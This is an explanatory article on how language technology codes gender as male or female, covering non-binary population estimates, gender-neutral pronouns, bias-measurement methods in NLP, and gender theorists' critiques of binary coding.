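# Binary gender in language technology, and how language models handle non-binary people and gender-neutral pronouns

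## What do gender, non-binary identity and gender-neutral pronouns mean?

Binary gender in language technology is the practice of treating every person as either male or female in software that processes human language, such as machine translation, chatbots and programs that extract facts from text. The field that builds this software is called natural language processing (NLP). A database may have a gender field that allows only two entries, a program may infer "male" or "female" from a first name, and a translation system may have to choose between "he" and "she" where the original sentence has neither. This binary coding fits most people but not non-binary people, whose gender identity is not exclusively man or woman. It also works badly with pronouns that many of them use, such as English singular "they", Swedish "hen" and coined forms like "xe".

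### Kinds of gender

In linguistics, gender first meant a way of sorting nouns. Feminist scholars began using the word for social relations between the sexes only in the mid-1970s, as Stańczak (2023) recounts in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*. Psychologists and health researchers use "sex" for bodily characteristics such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive organs, and "gender" for how people think of themselves, according to *Gender and sexual orientation* (2024), a guide to survey questions from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center. In Pew's polling, much of the US public rejects the idea that a person's gender can differ from their sex.

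Social gender is the gender a person identifies with, expresses or is taken to have. It has several layers, which may not match. *Beyond She and He* (Jäggi, Gygax and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional person named Alex who leads assertively, nurtures friends, wears androgynous clothes, has short hair and raised androgen levels, and identifies as a woman. A text that calls Alex "a woman" is accurate but omits most of these details.

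The other kinds of gender are linguistic. Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that determine the form of words that agree with them, such as the German articles der, die and das. French has two such classes and some languages have dozens, and they include nouns for objects as well as people. Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning. Father is male, waitress is female, and nurse is neither, although many readers picture a woman. Referential gender is the gender a text assigns to the person it refers to, as when "the nurse lost his keys" identifies the nurse as a man. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), whose *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* covers 304 papers, make much the same distinctions and warn that the linguistic categories map poorly onto the social ones.

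Grammatical, lexical, referential and social gender can all differ in a single French sentence, such as *Mon père est une personne réservée* ("My father is a reserved person"). The noun *personne* is grammatically feminine, so its article and adjective are too. It has no lexical gender, since anyone can be a *personne*. Its referential gender is male, because here it refers to a father. The parent's social gender may be none of these, if the parent is non-binary and their child still says *père*.

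### Non-binary people and their number

Non-binary is an umbrella term that includes people whose gender shifts over time, people who have no gender and people who reject the idea of gender. Transgender describes someone whose gender identity differs from the sex recorded at birth, and cisgender describes someone whose identity matches it. Read strictly, those definitions make nearly every non-binary person transgender, but people do not use the words that way. *1.2 million LGBTQ adults in the US identify as nonbinary*, from the Williams Institute, a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, classed about 58% of these adults as cisgender. Misgendering means referring to someone with gendered language that does not match their gender or stated pronouns. Nouns can misgender people as well as pronouns, as when someone calls a woman "sir".

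Estimates of how many people are non-binary depend heavily on the question asked. Canada's 2021 census asked for each person's sex at birth and then "what is this person's gender?" Respondents could choose male or female, or write in another gender. Statistics Canada's *Canada is the first country to provide census data* (2022) reports 41,355 non-binary people, or 0.14% of those aged 15 and over. Their average age was 30.4, compared with 48.0 for everyone in that age range. Among people aged 15 to 34, the share was 0.34%.

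England and Wales asked a voluntary question in the same year: "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" People who answered no could write in their identity. The Office for National Statistics counted 30,000 people who identified as non-binary, 0.06% of those aged 16 and over. Another 118,000 answered no but wrote nothing, so the count probably misses some non-binary people. It may also include people who misread the question. The Office later asked for these figures to lose their accredited status because it had found signs of possible bias in the answers of people who did not speak English well.

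The American figures are higher. Pew Research Center estimated in 2022 that 1% of US adults were non-binary, using one question about sex assigned at birth and another about gender. Its standard survey question is now "Do you describe yourself as a man, a woman or in some other way?" The Williams Institute's *How Many Adults and Youth Identify as Transgender in the United States?* (2025) estimates that 707,100 adults, just over 0.25%, are both transgender and non-binary. That count excludes non-binary adults who do not identify as transgender.

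Some of this spread is probably real, but a good part of it comes from the method. A census form lets one member of a household answer for the others, and that member may not know that someone is non-binary, or may not want to write it down. A sample survey can overcount, because when the group is this small, a few careless answers from other people can inflate it noticeably. Carpenter, Feir and colleagues (2026), who used the Canadian census for *Nonbinary and Transgender Identities and Earnings*, place the census shares toward the lower end of the credible estimates and caution that people may under-report. A range from about one adult in a thousand to one in a hundred seems reasonable for these countries, with a higher share among the young. Better American numbers may be slow to come because, as Carpenter and colleagues note, a 2025 executive order requires federal forms that ask about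 sex to offer only male and female, and bars them from asking about gender identity.

### They, hen, hän and the coined pronouns

Pronouns are what linguists call a closed class, a small set of words to which speakers rarely add. Instead of adding a new pronoun, English speakers extended an existing one, *they*, to refer to one person. In its generic use, singular *they* refers to a person whose gender is unknown or irrelevant, as in "Someone left their umbrella." *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns* (Renström, 2025), citing the *Oxford English Dictionary*, traces this use to the late 1300s. Some style guides nonetheless recommended *he*, on the ground that *they* is plural. Speakers also use *they* to avoid revealing the gender of someone they know, as when a teacher complains about a student without identifying the student.

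In its newer use, singular "they" refers to a named individual whose pronoun it is, as in "Sasha left their umbrella, but they are coming back for it". The verb stays plural, as it does with singular "you". In *Attitudes to gender-inclusive pronouns*, Renström, Lindqvist and Gustafsson Sendén mention that Merriam-Webster, the American dictionary publisher, made "they" its word of the year for 2019. Renström reports that by 2022 almost all the American participants in one study knew that "they" could refer to a non-binary person, while about a quarter knew the same of "ze".

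Swedish added a gender-neutral pronoun, *hen*, to *han* (he) and *hon* (she). A professor, Karl-Hampus Dahlstedt, reportedly used it in the 1950s, and the linguist Rolf Dunås proposed it in a newspaper article in 1966, according to The Local, an English-language news site. Dunås took the idea from Finnish *hän* and wanted to replace the clumsy *han eller hon* ("he or she"). Other linguists and some legal scholars made the same case into the 1970s, without much effect. Mai (2025), in *Pronouns in Bio, Pt. 2*, dates the word's spread in feminist, queer and transgender circles to the 1990s, while Renström places its use as a non-binary pronoun in the early 2010s. By Renström's account, the wider public learned of it in 2012, when a children's book whose main character is *hen* set off a national argument. The Swedish Academy added the word to its dictionary in 2015 (The Jakarta Post, *Sweden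 adds gender-neutral pronoun to dictionary*, 2015).

Like they, the Swedish pronoun hen can be used generically or for a non-binary person, and Swedes view the two uses differently. Renström and colleagues surveyed attitudes in 2015, 2018 and 2021 and found them more positive each time, first among young people and then among older people. Respondents still preferred the generic use. People who disliked that use tended to be traditionalists in general, while those who disliked hen for non-binary people tended to believe that gender is binary by nature. Readers slow down only slightly when they encounter the word.

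Finnish hän resembles these two but has a different history. Finnish has no grammatical gender, and the standard language uses only hän for both he and she. The word appears in the earliest printed Finnish book, from the 16th century. Nobody adopted it to recognise non-binary people, and using it doesn't imply that the person is non-binary or that the writer is avoiding the subject of gender. Stańczak and Augenstein mistakenly list hän with singular they and hen among forms that languages have begun to adopt for non-binary gender, although their introduction names only they and hen. An ungendered pronoun also doesn't stop people from assuming a gender. Jäggi and colleagues describe an experiment in which readers of Finnish and Turkish, which also has a single pronoun for everyone, read about an unspecified person and then chose a matching picture, and most chose a picture of a man.

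A neopronoun is a coined pronoun set. English examples include xe and ze, and German has xier and French iel. Hen was one too. Some are fairly old. The Gender Census (2025), a yearly volunteer-run survey of people who do not fit wholly into the categories of man or woman, dates thon to 1858 and ey to 1975. Renström distinguishes English xe, which is meant for non-binary people in the way that she is meant for women, from they and hen, which also have a generic use.

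An English pronoun has five forms. The sets below use the Gender Census spellings, but there are others, such as ze with hir instead of zir.

| Subject (… called) | Object (I saw …) | Possessive before a noun (… book) | Possessive alone (it is …) | Reflexive (… hurt …) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | him | his | his | himself |
| she | her | her | hers | herself |
| they | them | their | theirs | themself |
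| xe | xem | xyr | xyrs | xemself |
| ze | zir | zir | zirs | zirself |

*Her* is both an object and a possessive form, whereas the masculine forms are *him* and *his*. A program therefore has to work out the grammatical role of each *her* before it can change a text about a woman into one about a man or someone who uses *xe*. Verbs may also need to change, because *they* takes a plural verb and *xe* and *ze* take a singular one. French is harder still, because even with a new pronoun, adjectives and participles need a masculine or feminine ending.

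### Pronouns and identity

Knowing a person's pronouns is not enough to infer their gender, or vice versa. Some non-binary people use he or she, some use several sets of pronouns, and some ask others to use their name instead of a pronoun.

The Gender Census had 43,096 usable responses in 2025. 75.0% of respondents were happy with *they*, 40.6% with *he*, 34.1% with *she*, 22.8% with *it* and 8.8% with *xe*. The average respondent chose 2.2 pronoun sets, and 8.9% wanted none of *they*, *he* or *she*. Respondents were volunteers who found the survey through social media and word of mouth. Three-quarters were 30 or younger, and more than half lived in the United States. The question asked them to suppose that everyone accepted all pronouns and could learn them easily, so the answers reflect what people wanted more than what they used day to day.

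*Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect* (The Trevor Project, 2025) reports which pronouns 12,174 transgender and non-binary people aged 13 to 24 currently use. The Trevor Project, an American organisation that runs crisis services for LGBTQ young people, recruited them through social media advertisements. Of the respondents, 32% used only *he* or only *she*, 15% used only *they*, and 26% combined *they* with *he* or *she*. Another 17% accepted any pronoun, and 10% used something else. The sample includes transgender boys and girls as well as non-binary respondents, so the 32% is not the share of non-binary people who use *he* or *she*. But both surveys show that non-binary people do not all use *they*. Software that assumes they do will be wrong about many people, and so will software that records a person as a woman because a text uses *she*.

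### What a language model does

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible word is at a given point in a text. (The units are really tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words.) Developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing. Billions of times, the program predicts a word, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual word slightly more probable. Nobody gives it a list of pronouns or a rule for using them. After "The nurse said that", a model might assign "she" a probability of 0.5, "he" 0.2, "they" 0.05 and "xe" almost nothing, largely reflecting how often each word appeared in similar places in the training text. Developers then train chatbots further on example conversations and human ratings, which shifts the probabilities.

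Left-to-right models, the kind behind today's chatbots, predict each word using only the words before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each word given those before it, P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) and so on. To write, the model repeatedly adds a likely next word. Researchers also use these probabilities to calculate perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, which rises as the average probability falls. Masked models, of which Google's BERT (2018) is the best known, fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides. In "___ introduced herself to the class," a masked model can use "herself" to predict "she", but a left-to-right model has to produce the pronoun before "herself" appears, and that choice affects the rest of the sentence.

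## Where does gender enter a language-processing system, and why is it coded as two values?

A language model trained on raw text assigns probabilities to "he", "she" and every other word, but has no separate field for gender. Gender becomes a variable with fixed values when someone needs to sort people or sentences into groups, for example when a company wants to know who its users are or a researcher wants to know whether a system works worse for women than for men. Much of the two-value coding in NLP therefore comes from research on gender bias, which aims to make software fairer.

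### First names

A program that has only a person's name can look up the first name in a list that gives the share of people with that name who are women. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) compares several such tools, including Genderize.io, which pools name frequencies from many countries, and a package for the programming language R that uses US Social Security records. The program then applies a cut-off, usually a simple majority. If a tool rates the name Miaoran as 60% female, as in an example from *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), the majority rule labels every Miaoran a woman.

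These tools return only "male" and "female", so they cannot label a non-binary person correctly. Adding non-binary people to the list would not help much, because of the majority rule. If 2% of the people called Alex were non-binary, the program would still never label an Alex non-binary. Some tools can also return "unknown", but this means that the program could not decide. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), human raters looked at 17 usernames that a tool had left undecided and labelled 14 male and 3 female. Other researchers delete undecided names. As *Nonbinary Systems* (2020) points out about studies of gender in planetary science, non-binary people end up either in the wrong category or out of the data.

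For most other people the method works fairly well, at least where names are strongly gendered. *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) checked its name-based guesses against a survey of transit passengers in Washington and found that 94% matched the gender people had reported, but only about 87% did for Black and Asian names. The researchers considered keeping only names guessed with at least 90% confidence, but that would have excluded women and passengers of colour more than others, so they kept a cut-off of 51%. Persian names are harder to classify than English ones. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), two commercial tools disagreed on 13% of Persian names and 3% of English ones.

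*Who Gets Counted?* cites a 2023 study that compared the output of tools that infer gender from names with people's own answers. Every tool misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents. Such errors barely lower overall accuracy when non-binary people are a small share of users. Suppose 100 of a service's 10,000 users are non-binary, and a two-way classifier is right about 97% of the others. It labels 9,603 of those 9,900 users correctly and none of the 100, for an overall accuracy of 96.03%. Getting all 100 right would add one percentage point. A developer could gain almost as much by raising accuracy on the other users from 97% to 98%, and would probably find that easier.

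Using a language model instead of a name list changes little if the model is still asked to choose between man and woman. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) asked four models whether the owner of each name was a man or a woman, and one version of the prompt required them to choose one. The models' answers matched the researchers' own lists of men's and women's names 98% to 100% of the time.

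### Pronouns

In *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) reviewed 176 papers on gender bias and recorded what each used as evidence of a person's gender. Pronouns were the most common choice, in 34 of 126 older papers and 18 of 50 newer ones, ahead of first names and lists of gendered words.

The simplest method is to count pronouns. If a model writes 100 stories about nurses and 80 use "she" while 20 use "he", the nurses count as 80% female. A story that uses "they" adds to neither number, and leaving it out of the total hides it. Counting "they" is harder than it seems, because most uses of the word are plural. In "The nurse spoke to the parents before they left", the count depends on who left. Coined pronouns are easy to recognise but rare. One paper that Devinney and colleagues quote gives both reasons for leaving non-binary people out: the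 method could not easily handle singular "they", and the data held too few examples of "ze" and similar pronouns.

Even a count with more columns measures pronouns rather than gender, so a non-binary person who uses *she* is counted as a woman. Tests designed to be inclusive can also infer gender from pronouns. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) gives a model a sentence about a named person, such as an Alex whose pronoun is *xe*, and asks whether the person is male, female or non-binary. "Non-binary" is the only correct answer for *xe*, and "female" is correct for *she*. The test would mark a model wrong for declining to infer a gender from a pronoun.

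### Profile fields

Asking people their gender avoids having to guess it, but they can give only the answers the form accepts. *Beyond the binary* (Sanchez, Ross and Markl, 2024) reports that Common Voice, a public collection of voice recordings, offered contributors only "female" and "male" in its 2021 release. By early 2024 it had added "transgender", "non-binary" and "don't wish to say". Prolific and Mechanical Turk, which researchers use to recruit paid participants, required people to choose male or female, although Prolific also let them add their gender identity separately. Facebook, by contrast, has offered 58 gender options since 2014.

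Even when people can choose from a longer list of genders, anyone who analyses the data can still merge the rare answers or drop them. Some gender labels also don't come from the person they describe. As Sanchez and colleagues note, some speech datasets take theirs from listeners or automatic classifiers, so "female" in those datasets means that a listener or classifier categorised the voice as female. In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Cao and Daumé (2020) describe papers in which researchers collect years of a user's posts or emails and assume that the person's gender stayed the same throughout. A user who came out as non-binary halfway through would have one label for the whole period.

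### A gender direction in word vectors

Many NLP systems represent each word as a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers that the system learns from the words that appear near it. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Subtracting the vector for *he* from the vector for *she* gives a direction that points roughly from masculine towards feminine usage.

Gupta, Ramesh and Singh (2021), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation*, trace a widely used method to Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016). The method takes several word pairs, such as *she* and *he* or *woman* and *man*, and uses a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the line along which the pairs differ most. The gender direction, g, is a vector of length 1 along that line. Any other word, with vector w, has a gender score of w · g, its projection onto the line. For example,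 *nurse* might score 0.3, *engineer* −0.2 and *table* 0. To remove the bias, the method replaces w with w − (w · g)g, which gives every treated word a score of zero.

Because the line has only two ends, a word can move away from men only by moving towards women. *Xe* and *non-binary* also get a score, but if it is close to zero, it looks the same as the score for *table*. Any information in the vectors about non-binary people may lie in the other 299 dimensions, which the score does not measure and the correction does not change. For example, if the training text links non-binary people with mental illness, removing the difference between *he* and *she* could leave that link in place. Calado argues in *Some Myths About Bias* that methods of this kind treat gender as zero-sum, with two symmetrical sides.

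The choice of word pairs also affects what a gender direction represents. Devinney and colleagues mention *bachelor* and *spinster*, which differ in more than gender because only *spinster* is an insult. They also found word lists that include body parts and diseases, and a paper that accepts "*she* is to *ovarian cancer* as *he* is to *prostate cancer*" as an appropriate analogy. A gender direction built from such pairs combines differences in anatomy with differences in pronouns.

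### Swapping he for she

Training text usually mentions men more often than women. One remedy, which NLP researchers call counterfactual data augmentation, is to add a copy of each sentence with its gendered words swapped. For example, "The doctor finished his shift" is copied as "The doctor finished her shift". This method needs a table that pairs every gendered word with its opposite, but *they* and *xe* have no opposite.

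The procedure can make references to non-binary people relatively rarer. Suppose that of 1,000 sentences, 700 use *he*, 290 use *she* and 10 use singular *they*. Adding a swapped copy of each *he* or *she* sentence gives 990 with *he*, 990 with *she* and still only 10 with *they*. The text is now balanced between men and women, but the share of *they* has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. A programmer could also generate a *they* version of each sentence, but would have to write rules to change the verbs.

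Swapping gendered words also requires deciding which of the resulting sentences make sense. Devinney and colleagues quote papers that dismiss "he gave birth" as "meaningless" or "nonsensical". The sentence is unusual, but some transgender men give birth, so filtering it out removes true statements about them.

### Scores that subtract one group from another

After all this, researchers need a number for how biased a system is, and most of the common measures compare two groups. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a good example. It needs a list of masculine words M, a list of feminine words F, and two lists of topic words, such as career words A and family words B. Gupta and colleagues give the calculation in two steps:

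d(w) = (average similarity of w to the words in A) − (average similarity of w to the words in B)

WEAT = (sum of d over the words in M) − (sum of d over the words in F)

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If the lists are equally long, a score of zero means that masculine and feminine words are equally associated with career. A word such as *xe* belongs to neither M nor F, so it cannot affect the result.

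The most common measure subtracts how often the system is right for women from how often it is right for men. Devinney and colleagues found comparisons of this sort in 51 of the 126 older papers and 21 of the 50 newer ones. Only 11 of the older papers and 6 of the newer ones compared more than two genders. Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly when the person in the text is *he*, 90% when the person is *she* and 30% when the person is *they*. The male–female gap is zero, so the system counts as unbiased. If 1% of the questions use *they*, overall accuracy is still 89.4%, so the failure shows up only if somebody reports the *they* score separately.

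With three groups, researchers no longer have one obvious number to report. The example has two gaps of 60 points and one of zero, so a researcher must choose between reporting the largest gap, the average gap or the lowest score. This choice is manageable, but it makes the result harder to compare with older ones.

Some measures do include *they*, but don't treat it as anyone's gender. The Translation Gender Bias Index, which Gupta and colleagues adapted to Hindi, scores translations of sentences that don't reveal gender. The score is √(p_he × p_she + p_they), where each p is the share of translations that use that pronoun and related words. A system scores 0 if it always uses *he*, 0.5 if it splits evenly between *he* and *she*, and 1 if it always uses *they*. This is a reasonable way to reward a system for not guessing, but it doesn't test whether the system can translate a text about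 a person known to be non-binary.

### How common the two-value coding is

Several reviews have tried to count how many NLP papers treat gender as binary. Cao and Daumé checked about 150 papers that mention gender, asking among other things whether those dealing with social gender assumed it was binary. Only 22 of these papers were about coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. In *Queer NLP*, Weber, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite the whole set as papers on coreference, which makes the evidence on that task look much larger than it is. Stańczak and Augenstein reviewed the most papers, 304, and concluded that research mostly distinguishes only two genders, but they gave no percentage.

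Devinney and colleagues reviewed 126 papers gathered in 2020, then a random 50 from a later search for papers published in 2020 and 2021. Sanchez and colleagues read 107 papers on speech and gender published between 2013 and 2023 at Interspeech, a speech technology conference. The newest large count, in Ghosh and Wilson's *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), covers 189 papers from ten years of research on bias in AI, 151 of which dealt with gender.

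| Review | Papers to which the question applied | Papers with only two genders |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and Daumé, all topics | 84 | 78 (93%) |
| Cao and Daumé, coreference only | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Devinney and colleagues, first round | 126 | 118 (94%) |
| Devinney and colleagues, second round | 50 | 41 (82%) |
| Sanchez and colleagues, speech | 107 | 92 (86%) |
| Ghosh and Wilson | 151 | 138 (91%) |

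The figures are close, considering that the reviewers used different definitions and sources. They are weaker evidence of change over time. The drop from 94% to 82% in Devinney and colleagues' review may be real, but papers were collected differently in the two rounds, and the second round is small. In more than half of that round's nine inclusive papers, the researchers also had trouble putting their idea of gender into practice, for instance because they had few non-binary participants. Ghosh and Wilson's 91% doesn't show that the trend reversed, because it is an average over a decade that includes the older papers.

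Researchers now acknowledge this limitation more often. In Devinney and colleagues' first round, about a fifth of the papers acknowledged that gender is not binary but used methods that assumed it was. In the second round, about a third did. In Ghosh and Wilson's set, 114 of the 138 papers that treated gender as binary listed this as a limitation.

### Why researchers keep two values

The most common reason Ghosh and Wilson found for treating gender as binary is that the available datasets have only two labels. A study inherits the categories of its source. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares the genders in model-written stories with official US employment figures, which count men and women, so there would be no figures to compare non-binary characters with. Using pronouns to identify gender has a similar effect in English, where *he* and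 *she* are frequent, easy to find and, unlike *they*, seldom ambiguous about number.

Small samples are a more serious obstacle. If 1% of people are non-binary, a test with 1,000 people includes about ten of them. If a system is right about seven of those ten, its true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 35% to 93%. To protect privacy, *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), an audit of peer review, publishes no result for a group of fewer than ten papers. In the Canadian census, 0.14% of people are non-binary, and at that rate a sample would need about 7,000 people to include ten who are. The audit guesses binary gender from names, with the justification that checking fairness at a large scale requires some signal of group membership.

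Researchers can sometimes fix the shortage by using other texts. When Devinney and colleagues studied gender in news text for an earlier project, their category for people who were neither men nor women turned out to contain mostly mixed groups. They then collected a different set of texts with enough about non-binary people to analyse. The problem hardly arises when researchers write the test sentences themselves, since they can write as many with *they* as with *he*.

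Researchers also keep the two-value convention so that they can compare their results with earlier work. Showing that a new method beats earlier ones usually means using the same data and the same score. Devinney and colleagues quote one paper that adopts two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets" and adds that this is not a rejection of non-binary gender. *GKnow* (2026), which looks for the parts of a model that handle gender, uses a binary design because most related work does and because the models it studies rarely predict gender-neutral pronouns. The second reason is practical, but it is also a finding about the models that a binary test cannot record.

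Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) give a more principled argument for using two values in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*. They asked five models to fill the blank with a pronoun in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair", and tested whether putting an irrelevant sentence in front would change the choice. It did in all five. Kumar and colleagues allowed only a masculine or a feminine pronoun because *he* and *she* each presuppose a gender. Nothing in the sentence reveals the mechanic's gender, so the two are equally informative, and an unbiased model should pick each half the time. *They* presupposes no gender and fits any mechanic, so it is less informative, and there is no obvious share of answers it should get.

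That is a good reason for this experiment, but it relies on the generic use of *they* and would not apply to a mechanic whom the text has introduced as non-binary. Excluding *they* also removes the only pronoun that could not be wrong about the mechanic's gender, so the results don't show how often the models would have used it instead of guessing. Kumar and colleagues present the restriction as a choice of method and not a claim about gender, and a separate comprehension check in their study offered "nonbinary" as an answer.

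Other recent experiments have used three categories. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) asked models to guess the gender of imaginary schoolchildren from their writing and coded the answers as girl, boy or non-binary. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a chatbot as a hiring manager and signalled the candidates' gender in two ways. The first used 25 men's names and 25 women's names, which left no way to represent anyone else. The second used 25 gender-neutral names followed by pronouns in brackets, so adding a "they/them" version required just one more copy of the list.

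## What do gender theorists object to, and what is said in defence of two categories?

Gender theorists object to more than the lack of a third value. Some argue that a data field cannot capture gender, however many values it allows. Others object to the errors or their effects on people.

An example helps to distinguish these complaints. Suppose a researcher who wants to know whether men and women write differently collects 10,000 blogs, uses first names to label half the authors women and half men, and counts words. The women use "I" 50 times per 1,000 words and the men 45 times, so the researcher concludes that women write more personally. The figures are invented, but real studies follow the same pattern.

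### Gender as something people do

The sociologists West and Zimmerman (1987), in *Doing Gender*, distinguish sex, sex category and gender. Sex is a classification by biological criteria that a society has agreed on, such as a newborn's genitals. Sex category is the group other people place someone in day to day. They can't see chromosomes and rarely see genitals, so they go by clothes, hair and voice and assume that the body matches. Gender is the continual work of behaving in ways that others will judge suitable or unsuitable for that category.

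Their main example is Agnes, a transgender woman whom the sociologist Harold Garfinkel described in 1967. Agnes grew up as a boy and adopted a female identity at 17, so she had to learn deliberately what most women pick up as children. She learned from her fiancé's complaints about other women not to insist on her own way or offer opinions. Strangers already took her for a woman because of her figure, clothes and hair. Once people had categorised her as a woman, they expected her to defer to her fiancé.

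West and Zimmerman conclude that gender is "not a set of traits, nor a variable, nor a role". They also argue that people help to produce the differences they observe. For example, men are bigger than women on average, but their sizes overlap a great deal. Because men and women tend to form couples in which the man is bigger, the difference looks more absolute than it is.

On this view, the gap between male and female bloggers may be real without being a trait of women. A woman who often uses "I" in a diary may hardly use it in a legal brief, and she may write partly to suit what readers expect of her. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2014) found some support for this in *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, a study of about 14,000 Twitter users. They grouped users by vocabulary and found many different styles. Some groups were mostly women or mostly men but wrote in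 ways contrary to the average for that gender. Users whose language was unusual for their gender also had fewer connections with people of the same gender. These users may have been adapting to their audience or may have befriended people who already shared their interests.

Stańczak and Augenstein use the term "interpretation bias" for a mistake that is easy to make in studies like the blog study. Researchers assume that gender matters and choose an analysis that couldn't show otherwise. They are also less likely to question a result that fits a stereotype. If more of the women in the sample keep diaries and more of the men review gadgets, topic could explain the whole difference between the two groups, but a researcher who compares only men and women can't detect this.

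The theory is hard to refute. Davis (2017), in *Sociology, Theory, and the Feminist Sociological Canon*, asks whether "doing gender" only describes social life or explains it in a way that evidence could refute, and finds that much of the research using the idea misapplies it. West and Zimmerman count both following a norm and breaking it as doing gender if others might judge the behaviour, so almost any blog post would fit. The narrower prediction that people write differently for different audiences can be tested.

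West and Zimmerman stress how insistently people sort each other into women and men, and they don't claim that people in Western societies routinely recognise more than two categories. They quote a customer who could not tell whether a salesperson in a computer shop was a man or a woman, and who still remembered the unease a couple of years later. A two-value field could therefore fairly record how others see people, if its label makes clear that this is what it records.

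### Butler and Fausto-Sterling on sex

West and Zimmerman still assume that there is somebody who does gender. The philosopher Judith Butler, in *Gender Trouble* (1990), denies that a gendered self exists before the acts that express it. Butler calls gender performative, which means that the acts people take as signs of an inner gender create the impression of one. Devinney and colleagues relate this to sentences such as "I now pronounce you married", which bring about a marriage instead of reporting one. Gender takes many more acts than a wedding does, and in a 1988 essay Butler locates them in ordinary gestures and movements.

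Other people enforce gender norms, so Butler's claim that gender is performative doesn't mean that people are pretending or can choose a new gender at will. The textbook *Language and Gender* gives the example of a small boy who swaggers along behind his father with his chest out. The father probably isn't swaggering, so the boy is copying an idea of what a man is.

The blog study treats gender as a cause and writing as its effect. For Butler, writing in a certain way and signing it "Emily" are among the things that make the author a woman. On this view, a program that detects gender from style would be recognising a convention with no hidden fact behind it.

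Butler also questions the idea that sex is simply natural. Many feminists had treated sex as a fact about the body and gender as its cultural meaning. Butler points out that, if so, gender need not follow from sex, and there could be more than two genders even if there were exactly two sexes. Butler then asks whether sex is a matter of anatomy, chromosomes or hormones. Scientists had to choose the criteria, and they did so in societies that already divided people into men and women. Butler suggests that sex may be "as culturally constructed as gender", and develops this idea in *Bodies That Matter*, arguing that power limits from the start what counts as a viable sex.

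The definitions imply that gender need not mirror sex. The suggestion about sex is more doubtful, at least if it is about bodies and not only about how people interpret them. Astronomers changed their definition of a planet in 2006, but this did not change Pluto itself. Likewise, people chose the criteria for sex, but the bodily differences would exist without them. The choice of criteria matters mainly when they conflict.

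The biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling wrote about conflicts between sex traits in *The Five Sexes* (1993) and *Sexing the Body* (2000). Intersex people have chromosomes, hormones, reproductive organs or genitals that don't all fit the usual male or female pattern. Someone with complete androgen insensitivity, for example, has XY chromosomes and internal testes, but their body cannot respond to testosterone and develops a typically female appearance. Doctors have to decide which trait counts, and Fausto-Sterling argued that they have relied on social ideas about men and women as well as on biology.

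Fausto-Sterling and colleagues estimated in 2000 that about 1.7% of people depart from the standard male or female pattern. The physician Leonard Sax replied in 2002 that only about 0.018% are intersex. The estimates differ nearly a hundredfold, mostly because they use different definitions. Almost nine-tenths of the people in the higher figure have late-onset congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a hormonal condition that usually leaves the genitals typical at birth. Sax counted only people whose bodies cannot be classed as male or female, or whose chromosomes don't match their appearance.

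Neither figure measures how many people are non-binary. Intersex describes a person's body and non-binary describes their identity, so someone can be either without being the other.

### The folk view in software

Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, applies this kind of criticism to programs that guess gender from photographs. Keyes describes a folk view, widespread in Western societies, that gender is binary (everyone is a man or a woman), immutable (nobody can change from one to the other) and physiological (the body determines which). In one paper that Keyes quotes, the researchers suspected that a photograph labelled "female" showed "a man in a wig". They don't seem to have considered that the person might be a transgender woman.

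Software can adopt one part of the folk view of gender without the others. Of the 58 papers on gender recognition that Keyes examined, about 95% treated gender as binary, but only 60% tied it to the body. A website that offers "male" and "female" and lets users change their answer treats gender as binary, but not as immutable or physiological. This works for many transgender men and women, but not for non-binary people.

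Keyes argues that training a gender recognition program on more photographs of transgender people would not fix the underlying problem, because the program would still assign people a gender when only they can say what it is. On this view, even a program that guessed right every time would be objectionable. Keyes recommends asking people, or using what they write about themselves in their profiles. Better still, developers could often measure what they want to know directly. An advertiser who uses gender to guess who likes cars could look for an interest in cars instead.

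Devinney and colleagues found the folk view in research on text too, even though text contains no bodies. One paper they quote says "beard" is expected to be associated with male nouns and "bikini" with female ones, and suggests keeping such associations because they would help a program recommend products. This may work for the average customer, but some women have facial hair. Devinney and colleagues also apply Butler's theory to the huge text collections used to train models, which show little about how any one writer expresses gender and much more about the categories that writers maintain together.

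### Inaccuracy, harm and reinforcement

Critics say that recording gender as one of two values is inaccurate, harms the people it leaves out, and helps to keep the two categories in place. These claims often appear together, but each could be true without the others.

In the blog study, suppose 100 of the 10,000 authors are non-binary, with 50 in each group. If the 50 labelled as women use "I" only 40 times per 1,000 words, removing them raises the women's average from 50 to 50.1. The labels are wrong for 100 people, yet the result hardly changes. The errors matter much more if somebody uses the same data to train a program that guesses an author's gender, because it will be wrong about every non-binary author.

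A defender could reply that every program makes mistakes and that few people are affected. Keyes answers that errors concentrated on one population are discrimination, and that transgender people already face the same error almost everywhere else. This is a good answer when a program makes decisions about individuals, but it is much less persuasive as an objection to calculating an average.

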